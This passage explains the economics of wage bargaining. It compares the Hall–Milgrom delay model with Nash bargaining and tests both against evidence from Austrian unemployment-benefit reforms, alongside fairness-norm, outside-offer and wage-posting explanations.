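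Hall and Milgrom's evidence comes from the effect of productivity on unemployment. In the standard model with Nash's formula, when productivity falls, wages fall almost as much, so employers have little reason to cut back on hiring. With realistic figures, that model produces swings in unemployment only a quarter as large as those Hall and Milgrom attribute to productivity. The delay model produces the full swings, but Hall and Milgrom chose the chance of a job disappearing to get that result, so the match is not an independent test.

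The Austrian reforms provide a better test. Jäger and colleagues consider the delay model promising. It fits well for people who already have jobs, because they can usually keep working while arguing about pay, so unemployment benefits have little effect on what they lose from a delay.

People hired out of unemployment are a harder case, because Hall and Milgrom include unemployment benefits in what a job-seeker receives while the talks continue. In their American figures, a job has a 0.55 per cent chance of disappearing on each day of talks, so a worker could hold out for about 180 days on average. An extra $1 a day in benefits is worth about $175 over that time, after discounting. Half of that goes into the wage, adding about 14 cents a day over the expected length of the job. Including the higher value of unemployment and the higher wages in later jobs, with the chance of finding work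 held fixed, brings the predicted rise to about 24 cents a day. Nash's formula with the same figures gives only about 5 cents.

If job-seekers can't collect benefits while they hold out for a better offer, the same equations instead predict about 3 cents, close to the upper limit of the main Austrian estimates. Whether the delay model can explain the wages of new hires therefore depends on what happens to someone's benefits after they turn down an employer's first offer.

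### Fairness at work and wages that nobody bargains over

A fairness norm could also keep wages from following benefits. An equal split is less obvious in wage talks than in an experiment, because a worker may not know how much money there is to divide. But an employer might think it unfair to pay two colleagues differently because one would receive more in benefits. The employer might then adjust everyone's pay to the average benefit across the workforce, which a comparison between colleagues would miss. When Jäger and colleagues looked at the average benefit change in each firm, they found that wages still responded much less than predicted. This is evidence against equal treatment as the main explanation, though it doesn't rule out other norms, such as a belief that pay should depend on the work and not on a person's alternatives.

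Another possibility is that workers bargain with offers from other employers instead of the threat of unemployment. That could explain why unemployment benefits don't affect the wages of people who can easily get such offers. People just hired out of unemployment have usually had less chance to collect offers, so unemployment should still be their relevant alternative. But their wages also respond to benefits far less than Nash's formula predicts.

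Employers may also simply set a wage and hire whoever accepts it. Hall and Milgrom doubt that this describes much of the labour market, but they knew of essentially no research on the question. Even without bargaining, higher benefits could raise wages, because unemployed people could turn down worse jobs and employers would have to offer more to attract them. Jäger and colleagues point out that some models of this kind also predict that benefits have large effects on wages. To explain the Austrian results, such a model would also need a reason why employers don't have to raise their offers when benefits rise.
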